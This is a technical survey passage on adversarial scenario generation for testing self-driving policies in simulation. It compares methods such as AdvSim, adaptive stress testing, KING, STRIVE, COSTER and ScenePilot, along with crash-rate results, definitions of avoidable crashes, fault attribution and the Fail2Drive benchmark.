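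All of these methods treat the policy as a black box, so the tester only has to run it and score the outcome. They can therefore test any policy, but they find only scenarios that the template contains. A search of the cut-in template, for example, will never produce a car that reverses out of a driveway. Adding parameters allows more varied scenarios, but the search then needs many more runs.

*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) applies black-box search to whole paths. It starts from recorded traffic and alters the acceleration and steering of nearby vehicles at each time step. A kinematic bicycle model, which treats a car as one front and one rear wheel that cannot slide sideways, turns these values into a new path. The new path must not touch other road users or the path that the human driver of the recording car took. The second condition means that the ego vehicle could have escaped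 by driving as the human did.

Moving a vehicle also changes what the sensors would have recorded. AdvSim therefore deletes the lidar points that the vehicle reflected in its old position, fills the hole with simulated background, adds points at the new position and removes whatever the vehicle now hides. The self-driving software produces a plan from the edited data. The attack scores highly if the plan departs from the human driver's path, leads to a collision, breaks traffic rules or gives an uncomfortable ride. The search algorithm then proposes the next change.

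This procedure can expose failures of perception, such as missing a pedestrian whom a bus now hides from view. But the search keeps the ego vehicle's path fixed while altering the other paths, so it scores a plan that the vehicle never carries out.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing chooses what happens next at each time step, whereas the searches above fix the adversary's behaviour before the run begins. It looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. The method comes from aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that the method found several categories of near mid-air collision in a prototype of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, and that the results contributed to the system's certification.

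Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, adapted it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. They set the search up as a Markov decision process, the standard framework for reinforcement learning, with four parts:

- **State.** The positions and speeds of the pedestrians relative to the car. If the tester cannot read these from the simulator, a list of all previous actions serves instead, because the actions fix everything that would otherwise be random.
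- **Action.** A disturbance for the next time step. For each pedestrian it consists of two accelerations, forwards and sideways, and four errors in the car's measurements of where the pedestrian is and how fast they are moving.
- **Transition.** The simulator applies the disturbance, lets the car respond and moves on by one step.
- **Reward.** A number that penalises improbable disturbances and, far more heavily, failure to cause a crash.

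The reward is

R = 0, if a crash has occurred

R = −log(1 + M), at every step before that

R = −10,000 − 1,000 × distance, if the run ends without a crash

M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a disturbance lies from the average in units of standard deviation. The average disturbance is zero, meaning the pedestrian keeps walking at the same speed in the same direction and the car measures this perfectly. Such a step adds no penalty, while a disturbance three standard deviations from the average adds log 4, or about 1.4. The penalty for ending without a crash is so large that almost any crash scores better than none. Its second term, the final distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian, gives near misses a smaller penalty than other failed attempts. Among crashes, the one with the smallest total penalty scores best.

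That total is only a rough proxy for probability. The penalty for a single disturbance of ten standard deviations is log 11, or 2.4, while the penalty for ten successive disturbances of one standard deviation is 10 × log 2, or 6.9. The single disturbance therefore receives a higher reward, even though the ten small ones are more than 10¹⁹ times as probable under the normal distribution that Koren and colleagues assume. The "most likely failure" may therefore not be the most probable one.

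Koren and colleagues compared two ways of solving the problem. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible action sequences and mostly explores the promising branches. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. With two pedestrians, the network needed about 1 million simulator steps and tree search needed 1.6 billion, a figure that allows for 100 repeated runs. In an easier case with one pedestrian, the network needed 0.8 million steps and tree search 1.85 million. The network also found crashes with a smaller penalty than tree search did in all three scenarios.

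The car in this test followed simple rules and ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the kerb, so the experiment demonstrates the search method but does not show how a learned policy fails. The pedestrian model was equally basic. Koren and colleagues note that real pedestrians' movements could depend on the car's position and how attentive they are.

### Following the gradient

Black-box methods learn only from trial and error, whereas a gradient method calculates in advance how a small change to each of the adversary's controls would alter the score, and changes all the controls at once in the direction that improves it. *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) uses a gradient method to attack driving policies in CARLA. Its scenarios last 20 seconds, divided into 80 steps, and each adversary has two controls per step, one for steering and one for speed. With four adversaries,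 the search must set 640 numbers.

The program first runs the scenario with the policy driving the ego vehicle. It then computes a cost with three terms:

Cost = distance from the ego vehicle to the nearest adversary + λ × penalty for adversaries too close to each other + γ × penalty for leaving the road

The distance is averaged over the whole run, and λ and γ weight the penalties. The program adjusts the controls to lower the cost and reruns the scenario, repeating until the ego vehicle crashes or time runs out.

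The necessary gradients come from the same kind of bicycle model that AdvSim uses. If an adversary accelerates by an extra 1 metre per second squared for one quarter-second step, it gains 0.25 metres per second and is about a metre further along four seconds later. This calculation requires no information about the policy.

A change to the adversary also has a second effect: it alters what the ego vehicle sees, and therefore what the ego vehicle does. Including this effect in the gradient would require differentiating through the policy and the simulator's graphics, which is often impossible. KING leaves it out of the gradient and picks up the policy's response only in the next run. Where Hanselmann and colleagues could calculate both effects, doing so raised the time per iteration from 1.9 to 3.3 seconds, and the search did worse within the same time limit. They suspect that the second effect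 will become more important as policies get harder to attack.

Hanselmann and colleagues also used KING to attack TransFuser, which drives from camera and lidar data that CARLA renders without gradients. Zhang and colleagues therefore overstate the difficulty when they object that KING relies on gradients that may not be available for an end-to-end policy. KING does need an accurate motion model for the adversaries and repeated access to the policy.

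The method sets a low standard for plausibility. The cost function keeps adversaries on the road and away from each other, and the bicycle model rules out impossible movements, but no term penalizes behavior that would be unlikely in a human driver. Hanselmann and colleagues acknowledge that not all of their scenarios will occur often in daily traffic.

### Searching inside a traffic prior

STRIVE also follows gradients, but its search includes a traffic prior. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) describes training a conditional variational autoencoder on recorded traffic. This network represents each vehicle's future movement as a latent vector, a short list of numbers that its decoder turns back into a path. The network also predicts which vectors are common and which are rare in any given traffic situation.

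The search changes the vectors instead of the paths because a small change to a raw path may produce a wobble that no driver would make. A small change to a vector usually produces another believable path, such as one with an earlier lane change. The decoder also generates the paths of all the vehicles jointly and lets the vehicles respond to one another, so the tester does not have to choose an adversary in advance.

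STRIVE treats the planner under test as a black box, so it obtains gradients from a differentiable stand-in. It builds the stand-in by assigning the planner a latent vector and adjusting this vector until the decoded path matches the planner's actual path. Each round decodes the traffic, runs the real planner in it, updates the stand-in and moves the other vehicles closer to the stand-in's path. This last step uses four terms: one draws vehicles towards the ego vehicle, and the others penalise rare latent vectors, departures from the original recording, and contact with other vehicles or the edge of the road.

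The first of these terms weights each vehicle in proportion to e⁻ᵈ, where d is its distance from the ego vehicle, so it concentrates on the closest one. If one car is 2 metres away and another is 6 metres away, the nearer one gets 98% of the weight, and STRIVE reduces its penalty for rare behaviour by the same 98%. Rempe and colleagues introduced this reduction because the recorded traffic contained no collisions, and a car under the full penalty seldom caused one. The traffic prior therefore keeps the other vehicles realistic but constrains the attacker only weakly, leaving the bicycle model built into the decoder as its main limit.

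AdvSim requires the human driver's original path to stay clear, whereas STRIVE, by Rempe and colleagues, first generates a crash and then searches for a path that would have avoided it. Zhang and colleagues found that STRIVE took an average of 153 seconds per scene, about 46 times as long as their own generator.

Diffusion models are a newer kind of traffic prior. During training, the model receives recorded movements with random noise added and learns to remove the noise. To generate a new movement, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up over many steps. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation*, steer this process by adjusting every step:

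guided mean = predicted mean − variance × gradient of the objective

The predicted mean is the slightly cleaner movement that the model would produce by itself. The gradient shows how to change that movement to raise the objective, so subtracting it lowers the objective. If the objective is the squared difference between the vehicle's speed and a target speed, the vehicle ends up driving at close to the target speed. Other objectives keep it on the road, or make it avoid or seek a collision. Users can combine objectives without retraining the model.

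Li and colleagues apply this only to the background vehicles most likely to conflict with the ego vehicle's route and leave the rest to simple rules. Their model takes a selected vehicle's front camera view and directly generates its throttle, steering and braking. It replans at each decision, so the adversary can respond when the ego vehicle brakes or swerves, unlike one that follows a precomputed path. If the guidance pulls too strongly towards a collision, it can override the ordinary driving that the model learned.

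### Adversaries trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is another way to build an adversary that responds to the policy being tested. Koren and colleagues used it to find a particular sequence of events, but a tester can also keep the trained network as a driver and run it against the policy repeatedly.

Kuutti and colleagues trained a car to drive ahead of the ego vehicle on a straight highway and provoke a rear-end crash. Every 40 milliseconds, the adversary observed the ego vehicle's speed and acceleration, the difference between the two cars' speeds, and the time headway, which is the gap divided by the speed of the car behind. It then chose its own acceleration. Its reward at each step was

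R = min(1 / time headway, 100)

The adversary received a reward of 0.5 per step when the ego vehicle was at its normal headway of two seconds, 2 at half a second, and the maximum of 100 at a hundredth of a second. This kind of reward gives the adversary a signal to learn from long before its first crash.

The reward does not measure how likely the adversary's behaviour is. Kuutti and colleagues instead limited the adversary's acceleration to between −6 and 2 metres per second squared and its speed to a highway range, which was 17 to 30 metres per second in the basic test. They also criticise an earlier study in which an adversary without such constraints learned to approach the ego vehicle from behind at high speed, leaving it almost no chance to escape.

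One trained adversary repeatedly sped up and slowed down until the car behind was accelerating hard to close a gap, then braked as hard as it could. This tactic depends on timing, so it would be hard to reproduce with a fixed path. But each training run tended to settle on one tactic, and different runs against the same policy could produce very different ones. A tester who trains only one adversary may therefore see only one of the policy's weaknesses.

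Training also requires a lot of simulated driving. Each run consisted of 2,500 episodes of up to five minutes, or about 200 hours in total. Against a policy trained to imitate an expert, at speeds included in its training, the first crash came after an average of 563 episodes.

Limits on speed and acceleration still allow plenty of behaviour that no human driver would show. SEAL uses hierarchical reinforcement learning to try to make the adversary more human-like. Its network chooses among skills, which are short learned patterns of driving, instead of setting every acceleration separately. Kim and Choi (2026) point out in *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* that SEAL depends on a pretrained CAT model. Like CAT, SEAL changes the behaviour of a vehicle already in the scene. If no vehicle is close enough to threaten the ego vehicle, the attack either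 fails or becomes unrealistically aggressive.

### Threats proposed by a language model

In the methods described so far, a programmer expresses danger as a number, usually a distance or a probability of collision. Large language models can instead describe a threat in words, drawing on what people have written about crashes and traffic law. *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. ChatScene generates dangerous scenarios by reasoning from driving knowledge. LLM-Attacker uses several language-model agents to identify the targets of the attack, and uses feedback from the system under test to help improve the scenario.

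Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that ChatScene still relies on predefined types of threat. Their own system, ScenGE, works in two stages. The first invents the threat:

1. The tester describes a harmless scene in a sentence, for example that the ego car is driving across a corner.
2. The program retrieves relevant entries from a small library, which contains 27 traffic regulations from the United States, Germany and China, 100 questions and answers from driving tests, and 14 typical situations before a crash.
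3. A language model reads the description and the entries and proposes one adversary that breaks a rule in a believable way. It specifies what the adversary is, where it starts and what it does, along with the type of road and the state of the traffic lights.
4. The program enters these details into a template in Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes, and CARLA runs the result.

In one scenario, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked truck.

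The second stage changes the surrounding traffic to make the scene harder for the ego vehicle. ScenGE first records how background vehicles move through the scene. It compares their paths with those of the ego vehicle and the adversary to select the vehicles with the most influence and find when each matters most. It then uses gradients to alter a short stretch of each selected vehicle's path around that moment. The changes move the vehicle closer to the ego vehicle, which then has less room to swerve, and into the line of sight between the ego vehicle and the adversary. A further term discourages abrupt movements. In the example, a passing car would hide the pedestrian for a little longer.

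During the test, the background vehicles follow their altered paths as scripted, so they cannot respond when the ego vehicle reacts to them. If the ego vehicle slows down early, the car that was supposed to block its view may already have gone past.

KG-ASG also gives the surrounding traffic a role, with stricter rules. A small language model, trained on a structured collection of crash knowledge, picks one vehicle to cause the conflict and up to two others to support it, for instance by blocking a lane or pressing from behind. The supporting vehicles must not touch the ego vehicle, so it is clear which vehicle caused the crash. If the ego vehicle escapes, the program uses how it reacted to choose or refine the next attempt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues leave the exact paths to a conventional generator, because language models are slow and imprecise at controlling continuous movement.

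The language model in ScenGE chooses a threat without information about how the policy fails, so the policy may handle it easily. The threat is more like a hazard written down by a safety expert than one found by a search. The advantage is that pedestrians, parked trucks and red lights can be added to the scenario without a new mathematical objective for each. Li and colleagues are more sceptical of scenario scripts from language models, which they say require extensive prompt engineering and do not guarantee varied behaviour.

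### Working backwards from the crash

A generator can also start with the crash and generate the motion that led to it. Adv-BMT, an earlier method of this kind, places a new vehicle in contact with the ego vehicle and generates its path backwards in time. However, it chooses the point of contact at random and always sets the collision at the same moment. According to Kim and Choi, this often puts the vehicle in a position it could not plausibly have reached. Their method, COSTER, uses models trained on about 530,000 recorded scenes to choose a more suitable time and place.

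COSTER divides the road into small patches and predicts, for every moment of a recorded scene, whether each patch is likely to contain a vehicle and how fast that vehicle would be going. It then picks the moment when speeds around the ego vehicle are most varied, measured by their entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability that a nearby vehicle's speed falls in interval v. If all vehicles travel at about the same speed, H is zero. If their speeds are spread evenly over four intervals, H is log 4, or about 1.39. Kim and Choi chose this measure because earlier studies had found that crash risk rises with the variety of speeds.

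At the chosen moment, COSTER finds the patch near the ego vehicle that is most likely to contain another vehicle. It creates one there with a typical heading, speed and size and slides it towards the ego vehicle until the two touch, which produces the "collision snapshot". A variational autoencoder similar to the one in STRIVE then reconstructs the new vehicle's path step by step back to the start of the scene. It accounts for the surrounding traffic at each step so that the vehicle doesn't collide with other traffic on the way. COSTER generates many paths, groups similar ones and keeps five representatives. Finally, it replaces each movement with the nearest one from a collection of physically possible movements.

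COSTER takes about 39 milliseconds to reconstruct one path, compared with 536 for the model in Adv-BMT. Because COSTER adds a vehicle, it does not need a suitable attacker in the recording.

COSTER guarantees a crash only if the ego vehicle keeps to its recorded path. The method does not take the policy under test into account, so a policy that drives slightly slower than the recorded driver could arrive after the new vehicle has passed. It also handles only collisions between vehicles, and Kim and Choi acknowledge that it may miss dangerous moments with low entropy. One example would be the first car braking in a dense column of motorway traffic, all travelling at the same speed.

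### The methods compared

The compute figures below come from different computers and scenarios. Only the times for CAT and STRIVE are directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues measured both.

| Method | Access to the policy | Cost | Does the adversary react during a run? | What keeps it plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter search | Run it and score the result | One simulation per candidate | Only if the scenario script includes a reaction | Permitted ranges |
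| AdvSim | Feed it edited lidar data and read its plan | One lidar edit and one run of the software per candidate | No | Bicycle model; no contact with other road users or the human driver's path |
| Adaptive stress testing | Run it step by step | About 1 million simulator steps with deep reinforcement learning | Yes, during the search; the resulting failure is a fixed sequence | Penalty for improbable disturbances |
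| KING | Run it repeatedly and record its path | 1.9 seconds per iteration, up to 180 seconds per route | No; its path changes between runs | Bicycle model; penalties for leaving the road or hitting other adversaries |
| STRIVE | Run it repeatedly and record its path | About 153 seconds per scene | No; its path changes between runs | Traffic prior, much relaxed for the attacker |
| CAT | Paths from its last five runs | About 3.3 seconds per scene | No; its path changes between runs | Prior probability of each candidate path |
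| Guided diffusion | Its planned route and current position | Many denoising steps at every decision | Yes | Traffic prior, road and speed objectives |
| Reinforcement-learned adversary | Many training runs against it | 2,500 episodes per training run in the highway test | Yes | Limits on speed and acceleration; learned skills in SEAL |
| ScenGE | None for the threat; a recorded path for the surrounding traffic | A language-model query and an offline optimisation | Surrounding traffic does not; the main adversary follows its script | Traffic rules, known crash types, smooth movement |
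| COSTER | None; it uses the recorded path | About 0.04 seconds per path, after training | No | Learned positions and speeds, physically possible movements |

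## What the searches find, and which crashes count as failures

Researchers usually judge an attack by the share of scenarios in which the ego vehicle crashes. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) compares eight attacks on this measure, including its own method, ADV-0, which fine-tunes a traffic prior to produce paths that lower the ego vehicle's reward.

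### Eight attacks on three drivers

The comparison uses 500 nine-second scenes of recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, run in MetaDrive. The ego vehicle first drives through the unaltered recording. The attack then uses the ego vehicle's path to plan a new path for one other vehicle, which follows it whatever the ego vehicle does.

Three drivers take the role of the ego vehicle. The first repeats the human driver's recorded path. The second follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the car ahead. The third is a policy trained by reinforcement learning on unmodified recordings.

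The AdvTrajOpt attack shifts the points of a path step by step towards a collision. GOOSE uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary to shape its own path, and SAGE fine-tunes a motion model to balance danger and realism. The heuristic attack uses a hand-written rule to draw a smooth curve that intercepts the ego vehicle.

| Attack | Crashes, recorded path | Crashes, IDM | Crashes, reinforcement learning |
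|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain replay) | – | 19.0% | 16.8% |
| GOOSE | 20.5% | 24.5% | 13.9% |
| KING | 23.3% | 24.5% | 21.3% |
| AdvTrajOpt | 69.6% | 26.9% | 29.0% |
| SAGE | 74.5% | 36.5% | 35.4% |
| CAT | 90.1% | 43.1% | 36.8% |
| SEAL | 59.1% | 36.7% | 37.6% |
| ADV-0 | 91.1% | 45.8% | 40.7% |
| Heuristic | 100% | 74.7% | 69.6% |

The learned policy crashes in 16.8% of scenes even when nobody attacks it. This figure combines crashes caused by the policy's own mistakes with others that probably happen because the replayed cars do not react when the policy departs from the recorded path.

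Compared with that baseline, KING raises the crash rate by 4.5 percentage points, CAT by 20.0, ADV-0 by 23.9 and the heuristic by 52.8. The policy crashes less often under GOOSE than in plain replay, perhaps because the new path sometimes diverts a car that would otherwise have hit the policy's car. The gap between CAT and ADV-0 is small, and ADV-0's developers ran the comparison and adapted the other attacks to their own set-up.

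CAT causes a crash in 90.1% of scenes when the ego vehicle cannot react, but in only 36.8% when the learned policy is driving. Many planned crashes evidently fail once the ego vehicle can respond.

The crudest attack, a heuristic that the paper describes as representing worst-case physical attacks, has the highest crash rate. It has no traffic prior, and a high crash rate does not show that the ego vehicle could have avoided the crashes. An attack that always succeeded would also be useless for comparing policies, because good and bad policies would get the same score.

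### Failures without a crash

An attack that searches only for collisions can miss other failures. ADV-0 chooses the adversary's path by its expected effect on the ego vehicle's total reward, which depends on progress along the route as well as on crashing or leaving the road. Some of its scenarios make the ego vehicle stall at a junction or leave its route. In one, the adversary obstructs the ego vehicle as it drives straight ahead. The ego vehicle avoids a crash by swerving off the centre line of its lane, but then stops making progress.

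In a separate experiment, choosing the adversary's path by collision risk alone led to crashes in 57% of runs and other failures in 8%. Choosing it by expected reward led to crashes in 51% and other failures in 21%. Some of these other failures may not be faults, because the policy should wait if the adversary blocks the junction, and the reward drops whether the policy stops sensibly or stays frozen after the road has cleared.

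*DynNPC* (2024) counts only violations that the ego vehicle causes. Its search found 20 distinct patterns of violation: 12 kinds of collision, four in which the car got stuck, three in which it crossed a line illegally and one in which it ran a red light. One collision began when two other cars, neither of them aiming at the ego vehicle, hit each other while changing lanes and stopped ahead of it. The ego vehicle's perception system merged them into one large obstacle in the next lane and lost track of the car blocking its own lane, so the ego vehicle did not stop in time.

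### Crashes that no driver could avoid

The main objection to crash counts is that an adversary can ram a car that is doing nothing wrong. *AuthSim* (2025) reports that in many simulated crashes, the ego vehicle is driving normally when another car deliberately hits it from behind or from the side. These crashes offer little guidance for improving the policy.

To calculate the limit, suppose the ego vehicle travels at 15 metres per second, takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared.

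Stopping distance = 15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 8) = 7.5 + 14.1 ≈ 21.6 metres

If an obstacle appears 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 metres per second, braking alone cannot prevent the crash. The car covers half the distance in the half-second before it starts to slow. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, it then hits the obstacle at √(15² − 2 × 8 × 7.5) ≈ 10.2 metres per second. Swerving is not much better, because the car has only half a second left after reacting. In that time, even a sideways acceleration of 8 metres per second squared would move it only 1 metre, which might be enough to miss a pedestrian at the edge of the lane, but not a car parked across it.

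Small changes in the assumptions make the crash avoidable. Without the reaction time, the car stops after 14.1 metres, just short of the obstacle. At 12 metres per second it needs exactly 15 metres, including the reaction time. If the obstacle is a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, the crash is unavoidable once the pedestrian appears, but the driver could have prevented it by slowing to less than 12 metres per second on seeing the truck.

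Published definitions of avoidability vary accordingly. According to *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), a collision is avoidable if, at any instant, the ego vehicle has at least 5 metres of free space to the side or more clear road ahead than this:

v² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres

At 15 metres per second, that distance is 18.8 metres. The crash would count as avoidable with 20 metres of clear road, though the car in the example needs 21.6 metres. The words "at any instant" broaden the definition further, because most cars have a clear road at some point before a crash. The paper treats the resulting rate as weak evidence of a correctable fault.

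*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) counts a crash as avoidable if, after a reaction delay, the ego vehicle could still have followed some path that stays on the road and touches nobody. During the delay it must keep to its original actions, and the test disregards cars that hit the ego vehicle from behind. The program finds this path by using the attacker's future movements, which no driver knows, so the paper also checks whether a fixed braking response would have been enough.

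Another option is to test a competent driver against the same attack. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) filters training scenarios this way, using a rule-based expert with perfect perception.

### Keeping the adversary close to ordinary traffic

A traffic prior can limit an adversary to movements that human drivers make. *SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) divides acceleration and turning into 3,969 combinations and lets the adversary choose only among the 20 most likely, twice a second. This rules out sudden bizarre movements, but the allowed movements can still form an odd sequence. If the adversary always picks a movement one-tenth as likely as the most likely one, 16 choices over eight seconds can produce a path 10¹⁶ times less likely than the most likely path.

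A plausible movement can also make a crash unavoidable, as when an adversary begins an ordinary lane change while the ego vehicle is alongside. Cui and colleagues therefore add a network, trained on 300,000 simulated interactions, that estimates whether the ego vehicle could still avoid a crash by driving as well as possible. The adversary moves as close as it can while the network predicts that a crash is avoidable. *FREA* (2024) had already used the same idea, on the grounds that attacks without an upper limit can lead to unavoidable collisions.

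How strictly the search follows the prior greatly affects how often the learned policy crashes. In the MetaDrive comparison, the policy crashed in 12.5% of scenes when paths were selected by the prior's own probabilities, less often than under plain replay. It crashed in 36.3% when candidates from the same prior were selected for the damage they would do.

A realism penalty instead scores the adversary's path for physically implausible or unnatural driving. In the experiment on failures without a crash, the average penalty was 9.8 for random paths from the prior, 11.4 for paths chosen by expected reward, and 12.0 for paths chosen by collision risk. More dangerous paths were somewhat less realistic, but the scale has no cutoff for when a path stops being believable. The penalty also doesn't account for what the ego vehicle could have done, so an adversary that drifts smoothly into it might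 receive a low penalty.

### Assigning responsibility

Rules about fault can keep some ramming by other cars from counting as a failure. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a driving benchmark, follows nuPlan in assigning fault by the type of contact. The ego vehicle is not at fault if it is standing still, or if another car hits it from behind when it is not changing lanes. It is at fault if it drives into a car ahead, and it is always at fault if it touches a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user.

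These rules are easy to compute, but they don't measure whether the ego vehicle could have avoided the crash. The ego vehicle is at fault if it hits a car that cuts in 2 metres ahead and brakes hard, even though it could not have prevented the crash, but not if it brakes for no reason and the car behind hits it.

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents CARS, a generator designed to cause crashes that a careful and competent human driver would have avoided, as judged by a driver model set out in a United Nations regulation. In urban scenes from nuScenes, the model driver would have avoided 88.7% of the crashes CARS caused, about twice the share for the best competing method. It would rarely have avoided the crashes STRIVE caused, even though STRIVE searches within a traffic prior.

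The result depends on the model driver. Two alternative models would have avoided 79.7% and 97.1% of the same crashes. All three models avoided 73.8%, and none avoided 2.2%. The remaining 24% count as failures under some models but not others. The share avoided by the reference model also fell to 76.4% on Chinese highways and 57.5% on German roundabouts. Xiao and colleagues link the low roundabout figure to the reference model's reliance on braking, which resolves fewer conflicts when cars approach from the side.

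A crash can pass this test even if the adversary moved in physically impossible ways. When Xiao and colleagues tried a simpler version of their adversary, only 25.0% of the crashes that the main model driver would have avoided were free of impossible movements, compared with 97.2% for the full version.

### An adversary that must not crash

Zhu, Sidhu and Redmill (2024), in *Training Adversarial yet Safe Agent to Characterize Safety Performance*, remove the adversary's incentive to ram the ego vehicle. In their car-following test, the adversary drives ahead of the ego vehicle and earns the highest reward when the gap is 0.25 metres. It earns nothing when the gap exceeds 20 metres and gets its lowest score for a collision, so it learns how close it can get without crashing. Zhu and colleagues reason that a safer ego vehicle lets the adversary be more aggressive for the same overall result,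 so they measure the ego vehicle's safety by how much aggressiveness it can tolerate.

The tests used two versions of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), with minimum gaps of 10 and 20 metres. As predicted, the adversaries braked harder in front of the 20-metre version. Six adversaries each completed 200 car-following runs without a crash. When the adversary cut in from the next lane, crash rates ranged from 0.5% to 3.5%. The highest rate came from an adversary facing the more cautious 20-metre version, so ranking the two versions by crash counts alone could have put them in the wrong order.

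This largely removes deliberate ramming, though the filter for unavoidable situations lets some through. In car-following, Zhu and colleagues exclude only cases with a time to collision (TTC) below 0.2 seconds. At that limit, a car closing at 10 metres per second is 2 metres away, but it needs about 6.3 metres to shed that speed when braking at 8 metres per second squared. They also tested only two settings of a simple formula, and they knew in advance how the two ranked. Learned policies may fail in less orderly ways. Because the adversary avoids crashes, the method also cannot show how a policy would handle a driver who tries to cause one.

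### Searching the edge of the avoidable

In *ScenePilot*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for scenarios that are barely avoidable. They criticise FREA because its boundary depends on the driving program. A program may be unable to recover from a situation that is still physically solvable, and a developer most needs to see those failures.

At every step, ScenePilot computes a feasibility score and a learned estimate of the ego vehicle's risk of crashing. The feasibility score compares the gap between the vehicles with the distance needed for braking, allowing for some sideways movement. It is zero at the physical limit and negative when a crash is unavoidable. ScenePilot normally trains the adversary to increase the risk, but if the feasibility score falls below a chosen margin, it trains the adversary to restore the margin instead.

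The selected scenarios caused crashes in 89.3% of runs across SafeBench's eight situations, compared with 83.1% for ChatScene, 82.0% for ScenGE and 58.6% for AdvSim. The risk estimate and the feasibility score both contributed. When the ego vehicle faced a car running a red light, the crash rate was 37% with the risk estimate alone, 75% with the feasibility score alone and 93% with both.

The 89.3% is better evidence about the search than about modern driving software. Ruan and colleagues trained for 3,000 episodes on each route and kept the ten most dangerous runs. The three policies they tested receive only four numbers: the distance to the next waypoint, the car's speed, its rate of turning, and whether a vehicle is in front. A policy with only these inputs cannot detect a car approaching from the side, so it cannot avoid the crash even if the crash is physically avoidable.

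Better-informed policies did far better. Ruan and colleagues generated 100 left turns across oncoming traffic against CARLA's autopilot, then replayed them with other drivers.

| Driver | Crashes under KING | Crashes under ScenePilot |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA autopilot | 9% | 11% |
| AIM-BEV, with privileged input | 0% | 15% |
| TransFuser, with camera and lidar | 4% | 16% |
| CARLA's rule-based agent | 77% | 77% |
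| TD3, with four numbers | 20% | 57% |
| SAC, with four numbers | 60% | 79% |
| PPO, with four numbers | 96% | 88% |

TD3, SAC and PPO are reinforcement learning algorithms. The learned policy in the MetaDrive comparison was also trained with PPO, and the KING attack made it crash in only 21.3% of scenes. An attack's crash rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the ego vehicle and the scenes.

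ScenePilot's boundary may also be in the wrong place. Its calculation assumes an instant reaction, which is too generous, but limits the ego vehicle's braking to 3 metres per second squared, which is far too strict for dry asphalt. Under these assumptions, stopping from 15 metres per second takes 37.5 metres, compared with 21.6 in the earlier example. For a stationary obstacle, the weak braking adds more to the stopping distance than the instant reaction removes at any speed above about 5 metres per second. ScenePilot may therefore reject some crashes that a real car could have avoided.

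Crashes became rarer as Ruan and colleagues required more room to escape. For some of the scenarios, they report that the crash rate during training was 37.6% at feasibility margins between 0 and 0.1, 10.7% between 0.2 and 0.3, and zero at 0.35. Most of the failures were therefore close to the limit of feasibility, as ScenePilot defines it.

### Should a hostile driver have to be plausible?

Whether a crash is avoidable is a separate question from whether the other driver's movement is plausible. A crash is avoidable if the ego vehicle could have prevented it, however strangely the other driver behaved, while a movement is plausible if people actually drive that way, even if it leaves the ego vehicle no way to prevent a crash. For example, a driver who stops in front of a robotaxi and slowly reverses towards it is doing something very rare in recorded traffic, but the robotaxi may have plenty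 of time to back away.

Scenarios must be plausible if they are used to estimate the crash rate on real roads, but not if they are used to find faults. Limiting a hostile driver to ordinary behaviour removes much of what makes the driver hostile. Traffic priors are learned from recordings that contain few or no attacks. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* derives an upper bound on how much worse a policy can do in real traffic than against the adversary, but the bound covers only rare events that remain plausible under the prior. Deliberate ramming may well be too implausible under the prior for the bound to apply.

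There are still reasons for some restraint. Ruan and colleagues warn that relying heavily on extreme scenarios can make a policy worse at ordinary driving, and developers have limited time to fix faults. For hostile drivers, the better rule is to count a crash as a failure when the hostile car's movements were physically possible and the policy could have avoided the crash. Developers can then use plausibility to decide which faults to fix first.

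Testers should score unavoidable crashes separately rather than discard them. In the braking example, a policy that reacts after half a second hits the obstacle at 10.2 metres per second, while one that never brakes hits it at 15. Braking removes 53% of the car's kinetic energy before the impact, but the two policies get the same score if only the number of crashes is counted.

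## Benchmarks with unfamiliar obstacles and blocked roads

The searches in the previous sections mostly change how other road users move. A policy can also fail when no other road user threatens it, because something in the road looks unlike anything in its training data. If a policy hits a playground slide in a narrow street, the slide may have been too unfamiliar, or the policy may hit any obstacle in that street. Fail2Drive, which Gerstenecker and colleagues released in April 2026, separates these two explanations by testing each policy twice in the same place.

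### Pairs of routes

The benchmark has 100 pairs of routes in a CARLA town that covers about 100 square kilometres. The routes are 219 metres long on average. Both routes in a pair have the same road, starting points and traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA situation and the other changes a single feature of it. For example, a pedestrian crosses the road on the first route and a deer crosses on the second. If the policy stops for the pedestrian but hits the deer, it probably failed because the obstacle was a deer. The generalization gap is the drop in performance from the familiar route to the unfamiliar one.

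The changes belong to 17 scenario classes, which Gerstenecker and colleagues group into four categories.

| Category | What the policy should do | Examples of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Drive on as usual | Construction site beside the road; picture of a child on a bus stop |
| Visual, lateral | Steer around an obstacle | Car parked at an odd angle; construction site with parts missing |
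| Visual, longitudinal | Slow down or stop | Animal crossing; stickers on a stop sign; car ahead braking without brake lights |
| Behavioural | Do something it has rarely or never practised | Wait at a fully blocked road; stay behind pedestrians walking in the lane |

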